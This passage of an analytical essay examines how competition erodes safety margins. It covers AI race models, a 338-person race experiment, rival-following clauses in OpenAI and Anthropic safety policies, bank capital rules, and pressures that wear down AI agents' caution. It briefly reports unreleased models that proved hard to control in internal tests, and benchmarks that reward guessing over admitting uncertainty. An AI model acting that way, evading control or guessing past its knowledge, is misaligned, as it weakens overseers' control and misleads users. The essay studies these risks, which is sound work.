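| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

A higher μ makes the race safer because capability then matters more than cutting corners, but more information makes the race more dangerous. If μ is 2 and neither of two teams knows how capable it is, a team that cuts safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by only 5 percentage points. The extra risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway is just enough to cancel that gain, so both teams take full precautions.

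Now suppose both capabilities are public and the gap is 0.2. If the leader took full precautions, the other team could overtake it by taking slightly fewer. The leader therefore cuts its safety until overtaking is no longer worth the risk for the other team, at s = gap/e, or 0.2. The chance of disaster is then 80%. The leader would take full precautions if the gap were 1 or more, but with μ at 2 the gap is smaller than that three-quarters of the time.

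Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk. With two teams, μ at 1 and all capabilities public, halving enmity (e) cuts the risk from 67% to 42%. It is still safest for teams not to know the capabilities, which at the lower enmity removes the risk entirely.

This result depends on the teams choosing their precautions only once. They can learn how close the race is, but they can't slow down and wait to see whether their rivals do the same.

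### When rivals can slow down together

In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have studied when companies could pause together without a government forcing them.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold rises at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1, as safety research and institutions improve. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when at least one firm is above the threshold. A firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by β for each unit of its rival's.

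Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, and the chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, is the same at any distance above the threshold. A firm that races gains 0.5 units of capability per unit of time compared with one that keeps pace with safety. If both race, their profits grow faster by (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5. But a firm that slows down alone gives up 2 × 0.5 = 1. The outcome depends on where the hazard lies:

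- Below 0.5, racing is worth the risk even for the two firms together, and they can't sustain a slower pace.
- Between 0.5 and 1, each firm is willing to slow down if the other does, but not alone. Racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above 1, a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival races, so racing is no longer stable.

In the middle range both firms prefer pacing and may still end up racing, because neither can bring about the better outcome by itself.

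Faster safety research makes pacing easier in this model. If g rises to 0.9, the two cut-offs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so racing becomes unstable at a hazard of 0.3, where the firms previously always raced. In Trammell's model, safety work could leave a lab less likely to survive. Here firms that pace also use all the progress in safety to develop faster, but they take no risk because they never cross the threshold. This works only if they know exactly where the threshold is, since firms that keep exactly to an estimated threshold have no margin for error in the estimate.

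Fudenberg and Koh also consider a firm that can hide new capabilities until it releases them. With g at 0.5, a firm that races in secret for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress before its rival can respond. Pacing in the middle range therefore breaks down if the delay is too long. They suggest placing outside evaluators, such as METR, inside companies to report on unreleased models.

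*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), is less encouraging about transparency. It considers firms that can stop developing only permanently, and that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. Both race until disaster when trust is low, but two firms willing to stop almost always do so when trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and faster detection of a rival's stop can at first do harm. Each firm would rather stop second, and it loses little by waiting if it will quickly learn that its rival has stopped, so each waits for the other. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes fast enough.

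These models' findings about information conflict less than they seem to. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. But when two firms have agreed on a pace, finding out quickly whether the other is keeping to it helps both of them do so, if they already trust each other enough.

### Impatience, shared hazard and the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, splits the pressure to race into three parts. Three AI labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the total danger by enough. The reduction it requires is

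r + (N − 1) × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

The first term is impatience, the cost of receiving profits a month later, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. The second adds 0.50% because each of the N labs counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The third, the contest for commercial leadership, adds 7.5%. It depends on how much an early arrival improves a lab's chance of winning (κ, set at 0.075 a month) and on how much of the industry's value goes to the winner (π, set at one-half). The total is about 8.3%, 33 times the 0.25% that the labs would require if they set one pace for everyone.

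| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose κ so that the labs would spend 50% on capability, so the model isn't independent evidence of how strong the contest is. The share of the gap between racing and a common rule that is due to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, while removing it after the shared-hazard problem closes 39%. The average of the two shares is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed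 is 25%.

The model also produces risk compensation. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept racing at the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by increasing the share of computing power they devote to capability to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancelled 26 to 34% of the reduction in risk.

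### An experiment with 338 people

Models of a race rely on assumptions about how people respond to it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this response in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which paired up 338 online participants. Each participant ran a company developing a technology and chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, and unsafe choices also earned more points immediately. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two shared them if they were level.

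Unsafe choices built up a private risk. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk of losing everything, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. The rules imply these expected points per player in a race of nine rounds, the average length:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe round against a rival who always plays safe |
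|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

Even at the highest risk, one small cut in safety is enough to win the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of losing it. But if both players keep responding to each other's cuts with their own, they end up far worse off than if both had stayed safe.

Before the experiment, the researchers registered two hypotheses. They expected safer choices at the higher risk when they compared the 60% and 90% groups, and they expected a separate test of participants' attitudes to risk to predict their choices. They found no significant difference between the two groups, and the test did not predict choices. The researchers added the 10% group later.

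The remaining findings are exploratory because the researchers looked for them after seeing these results. The clearest is that participants tended to copy their rival's last move. Among those who were level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. People who played unsafe in the first round were also more likely to do so later.

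The effect in the paper's title has weaker support. Participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this effect depended on what they had just done. Of the two fullest versions of the analysis, one found it barely significant (p = 0.048) and the other found it not significant (p = 0.113). Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the links between one round and the next don't prove causation. Their results fit the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads by imitation, and a new experiment could test this by assigning some participants a rival programmed to play safe.

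### Clauses about rivals in AI policies

The safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic have both allowed them to follow a rival's move. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) states that the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the overall danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

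A footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause. If a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would add little to the total risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government to regulate.

The case for such clauses is reasonable. If a dangerous ability is already freely available from one company, withholding it elsewhere may prevent little harm, and the more careful company loses customers, revenue and influence. But every developer can use the same argument. Suppose one company's system creates a 1% yearly chance of severe harm, and four others then relax their safeguards, each adding 0.2 percentage points. The total rises to 1.8%. The first of these four companies raises the existing risk by a fifth and the last by only an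 eighth, so each step looks smaller than the one before. US nuclear regulators deal with this by adding up earlier increases, but neither company's clause required this.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. A commentator's post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged that the document as a whole was not much of a commitment. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Automated tests could explain part of that reduction without any loss of safety. The existence of a clause is also not evidence that a company has used it.

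OpenAI has since added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover its duties under Californian and EU law. The company says it will keep using the older framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI can loosen those extra practices when a rival cuts corners on safety, but it can't use the clause to avoid a legal duty.

Anthropic went further in 2026, when it separated its own plans from the measures it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This matches the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm would slow down with others but not alone. Anthropic described the problem honestly, but it also dropped a promise that might have reassured rivals who were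 willing to slow down.

Competition has not removed all restraint. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had proved hard to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest could be released safely. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Keeping a model internal also widens the gap between what a company has and what its rivals can see, which makes a slower pace harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

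### Lower and later capital requirements for banks

Bank regulators have loosened margins too, and have been more open about competition's role. In November 2025 US agencies reduced the leverage requirement for the largest banks. The parent companies had needed Tier 1 capital of at least 5% of their total exposures, which was the 3% international minimum plus a fixed 2%. The agencies replaced the fixed 2% with half of each bank's surcharge for its size and importance. They expected the overall requirement to fall by less than 2% for the parent companies, where other rules also apply, but by more than a quarter, or over $200 billion, for their main banking subsidiaries.

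The agencies argued that the leverage ratio was meant to be a backstop but had become the tightest limit for some banks. Because it treats government bonds like any other asset, it discouraged banks from trading them, which can make a market panic worse. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, voted against the proposal because less capital in the subsidiaries would make a large bank's failure more likely and more costly. Both arguments may be right. The agencies could have dealt with the bond problem more narrowly by leaving some government bonds out of the ratio, as they did for a year in 2020, though that would have made the rule less simple.

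In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority announced in January 2025 that it would delay its version of the latest Basel rules by a year, to January 2027. It cited uncertainty about when the United States would act, as well as competitiveness and growth. In December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee reduced a safety margin by lowering its benchmark for the banking system's Tier 1 capital from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. It did so partly because risk measurement had improved and some banks had become less important to the system. The committee also wanted banks to be more confident about lending.

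The European Union applied most of the new Basel rules in January 2025 but postponed the part on trading. In June 2025 the European Commission delayed that part again, to January 2027, so that European banks would not face stricter rules than their American and British competitors.

Regulators in London and Brussels were both waiting for Washington. Each could defend its delay, because a country that moves first may lose business to the others without making the world's banks much safer. The Basel Committee had agreed these rules in 2017 so that countries would not compete in this way, but it cannot force any country to apply them on time.

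### What holds a margin in place

A rule that binds every rival removes the most direct pressure to cut margins. In Gan's model, if only one lab slows to the coordinated pace, the others slow somewhat and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the improvement from binding all three labs. Under the old 2% rule for US reactors, no operator could increase a plant's output by convincing itself that a smaller margin was enough.

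Voluntary agreements on AI have not gone that far. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and independent audits. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each lab would still gain as much as before by going faster. The audits could still lower risk by improving safety work. An agreement on speed could conflict with competition law. Critics of government limits warn that such limits might mainly protect the leading companies.

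A common rule must also cover the rivals that matter. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a contest between the United States and China could start a race to the bottom on safety. They think China does not yet appear committed to racing to superintelligence, so the United States should improve safety both alone and with others rather than provoke such a race. If they are right, a country that believes it is in a race could cut its margins even before its rival has joined.

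Keeping the people who pay for a margin from setting its size helps preserve it, as when scientists rather than fishing interests choose the assumed error for Pacific fish stocks. But outsiders who set a margin hear mostly from those who bear its cost, and the people it would benefit rarely know it exists. Everyone who commented on relaxing the 2% reactor margin, for example, came from the industry or its suppliers.

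A fixed minimum protects well against optimistic estimates, but regulators can still lower it, as the US leverage requirement and the fisheries council's draft values show.

Slow procedures protect margins from passing moods, but they also delay improvements. The Basel rules that Britain plans to apply in 2027 will be about nine years old by then. It would be better to make margins easy to raise and hard to lower. The Pacific fisheries rule does this in a small way, because the margin grows each year if nobody acts. Those who want larger catches have to pay for better research or argue publicly for a change. They have done both, so the pressure continues, though the rule has made it visible.

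A margin is also easier to defend if its designers recorded why they chose its size. By 2000 nobody could find the reason for choosing 2% of reactor power, and Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer partly because the science could not support a precise figure. A written reason lets later managers check whether it still applies. It should list what else the margin might cover, because if it mentions only measurement error, people may remove the margin when measurement improves. I know of no study that compares margins with and without published reasons, so the evidence comes from individual cases.

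Another approach is to make winning less valuable. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add to Armstrong and colleagues' model a promise by every developer to give away a share τ (tau) of any enormous profits. The promise multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τ × d),

where d measures how much the developers dislike the causes that receive the money, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 have a capability gap of 0.4, so the leader's safety is 0.4. If both pledge half their profits and d is 0.2, enmity falls to 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The leader's safety then rises to 0.4/0.56, or about 0.72. Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain by joining such a scheme, especially when the race is most dangerous. The difficulty is enforcement, because a company that had won such a race might be powerful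 enough to break its promise.

### Pressure on an agent's own pessimism

Similarly, the drawbacks of an agent's pessimism are easier to see than its benefits. Users notice when an agent refuses a task, asks for help or takes a slower route, but they don't see the disasters this prevents. Customers who compare two agents on ordinary work will tend to choose the one that interrupts them less.

Benchmarks can add to the pressure. Suppose an agent would complete 90 of 100 tasks if it tried them all. A more cautious version asks a person for help with five tasks, three of which it would have completed. If the benchmark counts a request for help as a failure, the cautious version scores 87 and looks worse, even though it avoided two mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, argues that most tests of chatbots likewise reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

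A different scoring rule would change the incentive. If a success earns 1 point, a request for help 0 and a mistake −c, an agent with a chance p of success does best to attempt the task only when

p > c/(1 + c).

The agent should always try when c is 0, but only when it is at least 90% sure if c is 9. At that value, the bold agent above scores 90 − 10 × 9 = 0, while the cautious one scores 87 − 8 × 9 = 15. A buyer or regulator could choose c according to how much harm a mistake would do, but ordinary tests would miss very rare disasters whatever the value of c.

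No good direct evidence yet shows how much customers have worn down pessimism in agents. The closest indirect evidence is that experienced users of Claude Code approve its actions automatically about twice as often as new users do, and that researchers usually choose the strength of a pessimistic penalty by the average score it produces.

A fixed penalty or harm limit in a program stays the same until somebody changes it, and the developer can log the change, whereas a crew's habits in Rasmussen's workplaces can drift without anyone noticing. But one person can loosen the setting for millions of copies at once. Retraining can also weaken an agent's caution without changing any setting, so a developer would have to test each new version on the same dangerous cases to detect this.
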